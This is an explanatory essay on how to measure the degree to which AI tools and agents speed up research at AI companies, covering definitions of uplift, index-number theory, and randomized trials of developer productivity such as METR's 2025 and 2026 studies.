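# Measuring how much AI systems speed up an organization's research

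## What it means for AI to speed up an organization

Companies that develop AI use their current models to do research on the next ones. The models mostly work as agents. A person describes a task, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours, before returning a result. A researcher can keep several agents going at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

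How much AI speeds up an organization depends on its people, agents and computers together, so OpenAI does not necessarily do research four times as fast now. Several groups inside and outside AI companies have tried to measure the effect. They call the quantity *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises some measure of output over what the same people would produce without it. An uplift of 1x means no effect, and 2x means output doubles. Much of the disagreement about uplift comes from the choice of output measure.

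How much AI speeds up an organization's research matters for judging risk. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), based on an expert workshop, reports that heavier use of AI in research can leave people with less understanding and control of how new systems are built. Faster progress also gives companies, governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it.

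### One agent on one task

Most published evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for grading the answers. Some benchmarks consist of AI research tasks, such as replicating a published paper. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) assessed fourteen possible ways of tracking the automation of AI research and found benchmarks easy to run but hard to interpret. Real research has vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, lasts longer and requires coordination between projects. The benchmarks also focus heavily on software engineering and largely leave out the choice of which idea to pursue. Chan and colleagues think rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

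Even a perfectly realistic benchmark would not fully measure how much agents speed up a company, because companies don't use agents the way tests do. For example, a company runs many agents in parallel. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five, ten copies working independently will produce at least one success about nine times in ten. This helps a lot if an automatic check can pick out the good attempt, and much less if a researcher has to read all ten, but the agent's benchmark score is one in five in both cases.

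People also choose what to delegate. An agent that fails at most research tasks can be very useful to someone who knows which ones it can do, and staff at the leading companies know their own models well. A machine learning researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but a speedup that large depends mostly on the choice of tasks.

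Waiting also limits how much AI speeds up research. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions than people did, and somebody has to review at least part of this output. Agents also need steering. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Experiments also queue for computing power. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit the speed, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the same work still takes half a week, so the gain on that work cannot exceed 2x. Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants disagreed about how long such bottlenecks would last. Some expected AI to take over the slow steps too, and others thought the steps AI had automated so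 far were the unusually easy ones.

Finally, some of what agents make is of little use. For example, Kwa (2026) reports that his colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have had agents draw a map of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. They would not have written the code for either by hand.

### From agent runs to better models

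Several steps separate an agent finishing a task from a company releasing a better model, and each measurement method covers only some of them.

| Stage | What it refers to | Instruments that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | How long agents work, on what, and how often they succeed | Usage logs, benchmarks |
| A worker's output | What a person delivers with the agents' help | Randomized trials, staff surveys, counts of code and experiments |
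| Research pace | How fast the organization finds improvements in methods | Economic models; measured savings in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Overall pace of progress | How fast the developer's models become more capable | Indices that merge many benchmark scores into one scale |

A gain at one stage may not carry over fully to the next. Agent runs add to a worker's output only after the steering, checking and discarding described above, and that output speeds up research only if there is computing power to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is useful only when researchers have something worth running on it. OpenAI expects its overall pace to lag behind its counts of code and experiments for similar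 reasons. Improving a model takes a new idea, a way to evaluate it, infrastructure to test it at scale and a successful merger into the main training run, and a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

The last step, from research pace to the overall pace of progress, is different because a developer can also make its models more capable by training them with more computing power, without any new methods. So the overall pace can rise while research pace stays the same, and an increase in research pace produces a smaller increase in the overall pace.

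Anthropic's numbers from the first half of 2026 illustrate how much a speedup factor can shrink between code output and overall progress. The company reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated from this that AI coding tools made its researchers probably somewhat more than twice as productive overall, though some of his colleagues think this estimate relies too heavily on one metric. Anthropic wrote in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. These statements are compatible because the first concerns code output, the second researcher productivity, and the third the company's overall progress.

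Another approach is to measure how quickly the organization's models progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to internal evidence, and AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This approach captures everything that affects progress, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of computing power, hiring and human ideas.

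### What "4x" can mean

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. It cited a staff survey in which the typical answer was a productivity uplift of about 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, complained that outsiders could not tell what the figure referred to. He distinguished four notions that people confuse.

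**Serial labor acceleration.** Suppose a company lost all its AI tools and in exchange everyone there became faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The company's serial labor acceleration is the speedup that would make it indifferent to the trade. Kwa calls this serial researcher uplift, or researcher uplift for short. At 4x, AI is as useful as giving every employee four working hours for each hour on the clock, with no added fatigue. Greenblatt thought a 4x acceleration would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.75x.

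In **parallel labor acceleration**, the company loses its AI tools but gets more people, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company. At 4x, a staff of 1,000 becomes 4,000. Greenblatt considers this much less useful than the serial version. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, four times as many people cannot finish the sequence four times as fast, and they also have to coordinate. The same AI help should therefore give a larger multiplier when measured in extra staff than when measured in speed.

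**Current work acceleration** is the *speed uplift* on the work people do now that they have AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Speed uplift is the number of times longer a given set of tasks would take without AI. If everything a company did last week would have taken four weeks without AI, its current work acceleration is 4x.

**Share of work done by AI.** AI doing three quarters of the work does not necessarily make an organization 4x faster. Greenblatt warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a serial acceleration of 10x. People may spend much of their day learning enough about a problem to direct the agents, and it is unclear whether that counts as their work or the AI's. Measuring the share in lines of code also leaves out how hard or important the lines were.

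Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's researcher uplift at the time was about 1.55x. A staff member who answered 4x could still agree with him if they were thinking of current work, and METR suspects that many were.

People have trouble keeping these notions apart. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. It also asked how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The first answer should be larger, because splitting work between people adds overhead, but METR did not clearly find that it was.

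### Speed and value in one researcher's week

An invented example shows the difference between current work and valuable work. A researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, an experiment takes her 10 hours and is worth 10 units to her project, while a dashboard for displaying data takes 5 hours and is worth 1 unit. She runs four experiments and builds no dashboards, because an hour spent on dashboards would produce a fifth as much value as an hour spent on experiments. With AI, an experiment takes 8 hours and a dashboard takes half an hour. The project can use at most sixteen dashboards.

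| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value of each | Number made without AI | Number made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Dashboard | 5 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 16 |

Building dashboards is now the best use of her time until she runs out of useful ones. She builds all sixteen in 8 hours and spends the other 32 hours on four experiments.

There are three ways to measure how much AI has sped her up. Her new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, 40 for the experiments and 80 for the dashboards, which gives 3x. Her old week's work now takes 32 hours instead of 40, which gives 1.25x. The value of what she produces has risen from 40 to 56, which gives 1.4x. This last figure is her *value uplift*, how many times more valuable her total work is with AI than without it, after she has changed which tasks she does. In this simple case it equals her researcher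 uplift, because if she worked 1.4 times as fast at everything without AI, she would finish 5.6 experiments, worth 56. But if someone asked her how long this week's work would have taken without AI, an accurate answer would give 3x.

METR (2026) gives the general rule in a May note on task substitution, the shifting of time towards tasks that AI has made faster. Uplift on old tasks is at most the uplift in value, which is at most the uplift on new tasks. The old-task figure leaves out the benefit of shifting time between tasks, and the new-task figure is calculated as if people would have been willing to do the same tasks at their former speed. The gap between the two figures widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day between documents and code changes, which matter equally to the result. If AI makes code changes twice as fast, the two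 bounds are 1.33x and 1.5x. If it makes them five times as fast, the bounds are 1.67x and 3x, and value uplift is 2.24x.

Statistical agencies meet the same problem when they measure inflation. If beef becomes expensive and households switch to chicken, the price of last year's shopping basket overstates the rise in the cost of living, and the price of this year's basket understates it. Economists call the two indices Laspeyres and Paasche, after their inventors, and Konüs worked out in the 1920s when the true index lies between them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, carry the result over to AI by treating hours as prices. Write t₀ and t₁ for the hours a task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ for how often a person does it before and after AI arrives. Summing over all tasks gives

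uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

Value uplift falls between these if people divide their time to get the most value, and if doubling the quantity of everything doubles the value. The second condition also makes value uplift a single number. The researcher's limit of sixteen dashboards slightly violates that condition, so the two ways of calculating her uplift give different results. Matching her new output without AI would take 56 hours instead of 40, which is again 1.4x, but matching her old output with AI would take 27.2 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.47x.

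The first condition is more doubtful. METR points out that people act on the speedup they believe they get, which may differ from the real one, and that they sometimes use a tool in order to learn it. Suppose the dashboards were worth only a quarter of a unit each and the researcher built them anyway because it was fun. Her speed uplift on new tasks would still be 3x, but her output would be worth 44, an uplift of only 1.1x. That is below the old-task figure of 1.25x, so she would have done better to run a fifth experiment.

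Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which nobody would have done when it took much longer but many people do in quantity once AI makes it quick. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Doing months of work in minutes felt like an enormous gain, but he had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were not worth much to him. For tasks like these, the new-task figure can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

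### The missing comparison

Every uplift figure compares what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without AI. No one observes the counterfactual directly. A randomized trial approximates it by having people do some tasks without AI. Other methods estimate it, often using another AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute, used language models to estimate how much human effort software engineers' work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken without AI. It treats the implied saving as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

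A *confound* is another cause that changes along with AI use and affects the same outcome. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, while use of Codex was rising. The company's available computing power had also grown a great deal, which allows more experiments whether or not AI helps anyone. The same problem arises in applying Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires both a doubled pace of progress and a plausible case that AI is the reason.

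A *selection effect* arises when the people or tasks in a measurement differ from those left out, and it can make the result too high or too low. METR (2026) found that developers' rising expectations of AI were skewing which developers and tasks entered its second trial. If the people who gain most from AI decline to work without it, the trial leaves them out and its estimate is too low. Measuring only tasks where people chose to use AI tends to make the estimate too high. METR (2026) used a language model to examine 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x. Those factors apply only to the tasks that the seven gave to Claude Code, not to the rest of their work.

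Selection can also bias estimates within a single category of tasks. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raised productivity across the economy by about 17%. They calculated that people used it regularly for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times as fast. METR objects that the fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests people brought to Claude. For example, someone may translate a paragraph five times as fast with Claude, while the rest of a translator's work speeds up much less, even though the official list of occupational tasks puts both under the same heading.

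## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

Comparing developers who use AI a lot with those who don't is prone to selection effects, because the heavy users may be more skilled or have easier work. A randomized trial assigns AI use to developers or tasks at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including factors nobody thought to measure. Any difference in output is then due to AI or chance. To show how much chance might matter, researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of such trials.

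### Assigning people or assigning tasks

If researchers randomize by person, each participant works either with or without AI throughout the trial. Those with AI can then organize their whole way of working around it. But such a trial needs many participants, because programmers differ so much. In a trial at Google, engineers took from 4 to 271 minutes to do the same task.

If researchers assign tasks instead of people, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without. Researchers can then compare each person's speed with and without AI, so a small group can be enough. However, participants must be prepared to work without AI on any task they submit. METR points out that assigning people would ease this problem but deter more people from volunteering, since they would risk losing AI for all their work. Assigning people would also make real effects harder to detect.

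Some trials assign whole teams, which makes it less likely that a colleague with AI affects the output of a colleague without it.

### Trials before 2025

The early trials tested tools that suggest the next lines of code as a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before its general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers to each write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. A program counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, and programmers who finished faster earned more, up to $160.

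Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161 minutes, a saving of 55.8% with an interval from 21% to 89%. Finishing in 44% of the time means working about 2.3 times as fast, although people often quote the result as "56% faster". Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey et al., 2024) describes a trial that Google ran on 96 of its own engineers in the summer of 2024. They all had to add a message-logging service to the same ten unfamiliar files. Half of them could use three AI features in Google's code editor: autocompletion, automatic adjustment of pasted code, and code generation from a written request. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others.

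After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced task time by about 21%. The confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted result was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted result was. Like the Copilot trial, this was a company's test of its own product.

Set tasks make times easy to compare, but they don't measure whether people get more done in their actual jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed trials that three companies ran during normal work in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which developers or teams got access to Copilot first. At Microsoft and Accenture, the comparison groups had to wait for access until the trial ended. The manufacturer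 invited everyone within weeks, in random order. The main outcome was how many *pull requests* each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the project.

Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers invited to use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Because many developers with access didn't use it, comparing everyone with access to everyone without it would understate Copilot's effect on its users, but comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that randomization was meant to remove.

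The standard solution is to divide the effect of the offer by the increase in use it caused. If an offer raises use by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on the people it persuaded is 25%. This assumes that the offer does nothing for people who don't take it up. The estimate applies only to the people the offer persuaded, who may gain more or less than the rest.

Using a refined version of this method, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26%. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies an interval from about 6% to 46%, even with 4,867 developers. The interval is wide partly because in most weeks most developers completed no pull requests. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

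Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. The data from that trial suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, but the estimate is so uncertain that it is also consistent with a sizeable increase. Including these data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The evidence on quality was mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests, but a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded at Accenture.

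### METR's trial in early 2025

METR wanted to study real work using an outcome that AI couldn't inflate. A developer with AI may complete more pull requests simply by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) therefore timed developers on tasks they had described before knowing whether they could use AI for them.

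METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other work that the project needed, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed, except for 25 early tasks that METR randomized in another way. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

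When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could use ordinary search engines. Developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked and submitted the results to their projects for the usual review.

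The developers reported their own working time, first up to the pull request and then for any changes that reviewers requested, excluding time spent waiting for a review. Most also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reports. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% measured by reported time.

The simplest estimate would compare average times. By that measure, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But they also happened to be somewhat harder, since the developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

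log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast of the time needed without AI. The terms α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not influence the forecasts. The logarithms express the effect of AI as a percentage change, and eᵝ is the time with AI allowed divided by the time without, for tasks with the same forecast.

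Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (eᵝ = 1.19), with an interval of 2% to 39% longer. This is a speed uplift of about 0.84x, with a range of 0.72x to 0.98x. This estimate measures the effect of allowing AI use, and developers used no AI on about one in six of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR examined.

### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, gave them details of the study and paid them for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and the 54 machine learning experts a 38% cut.

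The developers misjudged AI's average effect on how long tasks took, but their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. They also had some sense of where AI was useful, because the study found no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time.

People sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. The freelancers with Copilot in 2022 estimated a productivity gain of 35%, well below the gain that Peng and colleagues measured. So no fixed correction would turn workers' estimates into measured effects.

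It is unclear why the developers in METR's trial believed they were faster with AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. They were also idle somewhat more often. One developer said that working with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Some may have been willing to give up a little speed for easier work, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the slowdown.

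### Possible explanations for the slowdown

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on ten. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so they present these findings as suggestive.

One of the five is overoptimism. Developers were free to ignore AI, so it should not have slowed down anyone who judged its effects correctly and cared only about speed. But developers who wrongly believed that it saved time had no reason to stop using it.

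The other four concern the developers, their projects and the tools:

- The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they had often done before.
- The projects were large and complicated. Developers reported that the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, and that they then had to find and undo these changes.
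- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. On the recorded tasks, checking and cleaning up took about 9% of their time.
- Much of what a developer needs to know about an old project isn't written down. For example, one explained that the AI didn't know a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions.

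Cheating and outdated models are unlikely to explain the slowdown. METR found AI use in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where AI was forbidden, and most developers used models that were among the best at the time. METR also found a slowdown when it used other ways of measuring time and calculating the estimate.

### Objections

Sixteen developers are too few to represent programmers in general, as Becker and colleagues say. The estimate of AI's effect on these developers also depends on the number of tasks, which was 246. Three quarters of the developers appear to have been slower with AI, so the average does not depend on one or two of them. The researchers also recalculated the confidence interval using methods that allow for similarities between tasks done by the same developer. Most methods gave similar results, and one gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at a slowdown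 of only 2%, so the trial is much stronger evidence against the 24% time saving that the developers expected than for a slowdown of any particular size.

**They had too little practice with the tool.** More than half of the participants had never used Cursor. Willison (2025) suggested that working well with AI takes much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial measured developers who were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied that participants in some earlier trials had no more experience with their tools and still became faster. Over 90% of METR's participants had also used language models before, and the experts who predicted a large speedup knew that the participants had limited experience with Cursor.

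There is little data on the effect of practice. METR found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. It reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which seemed to support Willison's view. But a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. He was slower with AI, and including him reduces the estimated speedup for the experienced group from about 25% to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to settle the question, and Rush agreed that some skills may only appear after hundreds of hours. He added that in any trial, very experienced users who have lost practice at working without AI will seem to gain more from it, even though it hasn't made them any faster than they used to be.

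**The developers knew the code unusually well.** The researchers accept this, and count familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown. It doesn't bias the result for these developers, but it limits who else the result applies to. The same tools could well have sped up someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code. Developers in the trial praised AI for help with things they hadn't done before. One estimated that using a particular feature of the version-control system Git for the first time would have taken three more hours without AI.

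**Defining tasks in advance can give the wrong picture of AI's value**, because the list may miss tasks that only AI makes worth doing. It keeps AI from inflating the outcome, but it also means that the trial measured speed uplift rather than value uplift.

Even on a fixed task, developers can choose how much to do. With AI, they might add tests or tidy up nearby code, and so take longer but deliver more. The developers in the trial did write more code per task with AI, though the difference could have been chance. If extra work caused the slowdown, those who said AI had led them to do more than planned should have been slowed down the most, but they were slowed down less than the others. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because it relies on developers' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done.

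### Why earlier trials found speedups

| Trial | Participants | Unit of assignment | Outcome | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers | Person | Time on one set task | 56% less (21% to 89% less) |
| Three companies, 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers | Person or team | Pull requests per week | 26% more (about 6% to 46% more) |
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | Person | Time on one set task | 21% less (40% less to 3% more) |
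| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Task | Time on the developer's own tasks | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |

The tasks are a more likely explanation for the difference than the quality of the AI, since METR's participants had the strongest models of the four trials and were the only ones who slowed down. The freelancers wrote a small HTTP server from scratch, which required no knowledge of an existing project, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. The freelancers' work was complete once it passed twelve tests that they could see, while METR's participants had to satisfy colleagues who also cared about style, documentation and how a change would fit with the rest of the project. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also attributes the difference between these two trials to the complexity of the tasks.

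How much AI speeds up developers may depend less on their general programming experience than on how well they know the particular code. Peng et al. and Cui et al. found larger gains among less experienced developers. But Google's engineers were experienced professionals, and the more senior ones seemed to gain at least as much from AI as the others, though the trial was small. Unlike METR's participants, Google's engineers were working on files that were new to them. This fits METR's finding that developers lost the most time on familiar kinds of tasks.

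The trials at the three companies involved real work, but they are harder to compare with METR's because they counted pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request is fairly stable within a company. But they didn't directly measure how much useful work each one contained, so some of the 26% increase could come from developers dividing their work into pull requests differently.

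Studies in this field often measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different indicators of productivity or related concepts. A single study typically used five. They concluded that AI can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple claim that holds in every setting.

METR's 19% slowdown comes from one such setting at one time. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out and before coding agents that work alone for hours were widely used. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. By February 2026, METR thought this had probably happened, based partly on a second trial with serious selection problems. The 19% figure is therefore not an estimate of AI's current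 effect on developers or of its effect, then or now, on research at an AI company.

### What a task-level trial leaves out

Randomized trials measure only the time a person spends on a task, and an organization's speed depends on more than that. This would be true even of a trial with thousands of participants, current tools and perfect records of how long each task took.

METR's trial did not measure the work that a task creates for colleagues. Participants recorded the time they spent responding to reviews, but nobody recorded how long the reviewers spent. If AI lets a developer finish in half the time but a colleague then needs an extra hour to check the result, the trial counts only the time saved by the developer.

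Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because companies choose when to adopt. They found signs that developers became more productive at coding without a matching increase in the companies' software output. After companies introduced agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

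Other drawbacks appear only after the task is over. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people building a website got more done when agents wrote the code than when they wrote most of it themselves, but they understood the code less well. A trial that measures only the time taken to complete a task would capture the gain but miss any time lost later, when someone has to change code that nobody fully understands.

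Shared computing power causes a different problem, which can also distort trials that assign people rather than tasks. Suppose ten researchers share a computing cluster that can run 100 experiments a week, and each submits ten. Five of them are then given AI in a trial and start submitting twenty each, so the cluster receives 150 requests. If it shares its capacity in proportion to requests, each researcher with AI completes about 13 experiments and each of the others about 7. Comparing the two groups suggests that AI doubles output, but the ten researchers together still run only 100 experiments a week, because those with AI have taken computing time from their colleagues. A task-level trial that records only working time would also fail to capture the limit on computing power. If AI halves the work of preparing an experiment, the measured uplift is 2x even if the experiment then waits in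 a queue for a week.

A trial that assigns tasks to developers also can't show whether those tasks were worth doing. Dropping an unpromising project early or picking a better one can speed up research a great deal, and AI may make these decisions better or worse.

Finally, task-level trials miss work that nobody would attempt without AI. Developers in these trials can only sensibly submit tasks they would be willing to do by hand, because any task may be randomly assigned to the group without AI. A research team with thousands of agents might try fifty variations of an idea where it would once have tried two, and no list of ordinary tasks would include the other forty-eight. Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI for several months would capture some of this extra work, though someone would still have to judge how much it was worth. To also capture the effects on colleagues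 and shared computers, researchers would have to randomly assign whole companies. Only a handful of companies develop the leading models, and none is likely to give up AI to serve as the comparison group.

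## Why randomized trials became harder to run

In METR's first trial, experienced developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed that. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but warns that they are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

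Ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 others. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience, and the data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. As before, developers described each task in advance, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

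The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speed uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in conversation. But it calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The confidence intervals account for random variation, but the trial's bigger problem was that it was missing certain developers and tasks.

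### Missing developers and missing tasks

During 2025, many open-source developers began using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When METR invited people to the second trial, more of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial felt torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI.

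The people who refused were probably those who expected the most from AI. Some of them probably would have gained the most, because developers in the first trial had some sense of where AI was useful, even though they overestimated its average effect. Losing these people would make the later trial's estimate too low. Skeptics had no similar reason to stay away, because they could ignore AI even on the tasks where METR allowed it.

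In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours each and the other four to 2 hours each. All ten take 100 hours without AI and 62 with it, a saving of 38%. But she is unwilling to do the last four without AI, so she submits only the first six, and the trial finds a saving of 10%.

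Randomization can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit. Adding more developers like her would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. The trial could even show a slowdown when AI saved time overall. If the six submitted tasks had taken 11 hours with AI instead of 9, the trial would have shown a 10% slowdown, even though AI would have saved her 26% of her time across all ten tasks.

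METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but even a minority of tasks can change the overall result a lot. Suppose the tasks that the new recruits submitted made up three quarters of their work, measured in hours without AI, and AI saved 4% on them. If AI saved 20% on the remaining quarter, the overall saving would be 8%. If it saved 80%, the overall saving would be 23%. The trial has no data on the remaining quarter, so its results are consistent with either case. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

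That bound applies to speed uplift. The gain in value could be smaller, because some of the missing tasks may be ones that nobody would have done without AI. The developer with the 20-hour tasks, for example, might have skipped them.

The pay cut probably made selection worse, since someone who would do a tedious job by hand for $150 an hour may refuse to do it for $50. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection problem. But pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

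### Unfinished tasks, quality and overlapping hours

METR judged the trial's other problems to be less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining no-AI times are too short, and the trial underestimates the benefit of AI. If they gave up for unrelated reasons, the missing data makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

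Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. This could bias the measured speedup in either direction. The trial would understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write extra tests, and overstate the benefit if they saved time by accepting worse code from an agent.

Agents also made working time hard to define. Developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked, then struggled to report how long the first task had taken.

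Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task would have taken her an hour by hand. From start to finish it took 70 minutes, so by that measure AI slowed her down. If she counts only the time she spent on it, it took 20 minutes, and AI made her three times as fast. The first figure leaves out the other work she did in the meantime, while the second leaves out any time she lost switching between tasks, which could be considerable with five agents running.

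When a participant's tasks overlap, the amount she finishes in a day can't be used to isolate the effect of AI. METR's design randomizes individual tasks, so a single day can include some tasks with AI and others without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives overlapping work, along with selection, as a reason why this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

### Other ways to run a trial

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Three of them (questionnaires, data on how developers use AI, and tests of agents working alone) do not involve randomly assigning AI to people. The other three are changes to the trial.

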